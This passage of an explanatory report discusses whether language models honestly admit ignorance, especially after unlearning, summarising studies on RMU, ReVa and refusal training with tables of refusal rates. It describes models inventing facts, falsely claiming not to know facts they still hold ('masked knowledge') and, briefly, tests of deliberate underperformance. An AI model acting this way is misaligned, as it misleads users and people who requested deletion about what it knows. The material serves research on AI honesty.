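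Admissions on one subject may not carry over to another. Binder and colleagues' training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own answers from 32.6% to 49.4%, but the trained models showed no clear improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge or on a test of deliberate underperformance.

To reward a model for admitting that an account is incomplete, a developer has to know what is missing. For invented people, the developer can know this and could use their full lists of facts in training. For real people, the developer could only reward a general warning such as "there may be more". That warning would usually be true, but a model that added it to every list would be no better grounded than one that always claimed its list was complete.

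### Honest answers after unlearning

Unlearning makes these distinctions harder to draw, because the developer wants the model to have no answer. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) require unlearning to remove the chosen facts and leave the model's other knowledge and honesty intact. When asked about a deleted fact, the model should admit that it doesn't know, and keep to that answer when asked again. They count the model as dishonest if it confidently states the deleted fact, invents a substitute, or admits ignorance and then abandons that admission.

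Nine existing methods for removing knowledge from a language model each failed at least one requirement in tests that mainly used a model called Zephyr 7B and questions about hazardous biology. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal states, removed the knowledge best while preserving other abilities, but the resulting model rarely admitted ignorance and often made things up. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, it invented a description of the drug.

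Gu and colleagues measured how often a model declined to answer, then asked the models that declined whether they were sure they didn't know. The share of questions declined in both rounds is the share declined in the first round multiplied by the share of those refusals that the model repeated in the second. The table includes ReVa, which is their own method, and BLUR, which is related to RMU.

| Zephyr 7B after | Declined at first | Declined in both rounds |
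|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training on refusals | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa starts with 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has. It averages the model's internal states just before the model responds that it doesn't know, then trains the model to enter a similar state when given text about the deleted subject. The effect weakened over a longer test, in which the model declined 64% of questions in the first round but 25% in the fifth.

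A model's admission of ignorance can be misleading if the model was trained on refusals alone. In a second model, with 8 billion weights, this training left accuracy on the multiple-choice questions at 70.7%, almost unchanged from 71.1%. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge. The trained model declined 15.0% of the open questions, up from 5.9%, but it maintained only about a third of those refusals in the follow-up. It therefore declined about 5.3% of questions in both rounds, slightly less than the original model's 5.6%.

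Some models seemed to choose "I don't know" only because of its position among the options. Gu and colleagues added it as the last option in the multiple-choice test, and the second model chose it 71.0% of the time after NPO. When they replaced it with an irrelevant remark about the weather in California, the model chose that 71.1% of the time. When they shuffled the options for Zephyr, the NPO version chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant remark 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Before unlearning, Zephyr had chosen them 10% and 4% of the time, so the original model's choices depended more clearly on what the option meant.

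The refusal measure counts "I can't answer that" together with "I don't know", which is a weakness when judging honesty. A model that knows a fact can decline to share it without being dishonest, as long as it doesn't claim ignorance. The refusal training included replies of this kind, saying that the model could not provide information about biological weapons. If a model that knew the answer declined in this way, then answered "no" when asked whether it was sure it didn't know, the test would mark it as inconsistent, even though "no" was the honest answer. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect consistency score.

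### Is "I don't know" true if the fact can come back?

Deeb and Roger found that after RMU, retraining a model on other facts often restores the deleted ones. Gu and colleagues didn't test their own models this way. Suppose RMU has deleted Varnholt's employer from a model, and the model replies that it doesn't know where she works. If retraining it on other people's employers then brings back the company's name, whether the reply was true depends on what "know" means.

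If knowing means being able to produce or recognise the answer, the reply can be true. Models that had gone through RMU did little better in Dingeto's recognition test than on questions whose answers they had never known, and they couldn't use the answer in ordinary conversation. If not knowing means that the weights hold no trace of the fact, the reply was false. Most users only need to know whether the model can give them the answer, so that they can decide whether to look elsewhere. If Varnholt asked for the deletion, she needs to know whether any trace remains, because someone with access to the weights might recover the name.

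When knowledge is masked, the reply is false in both senses, because the model can still pick the right answer from a list of options. The same would apply to a model that denied knowing the employer and then named the company when asked in different words. ReVa's admissions of ignorance are more likely to be true. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to the original Zephyr without first applying RMU, the model kept its knowledge and declined to answer only about 2% of questions. The model rarely admitted ignorance until its knowledge had been disrupted, which is some evidence that the admissions are grounded.

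A model can't run a relearning test on itself during a conversation, so it has no basis for claiming that a fact has been removed from its weights. An honest reply to Varnholt would say that the model can't name her employer, and would make no claim about whether the name is still stored. The developer can run the test, so the developer is responsible for misleading her if it presents the model's "I don't know" as proof of deletion.
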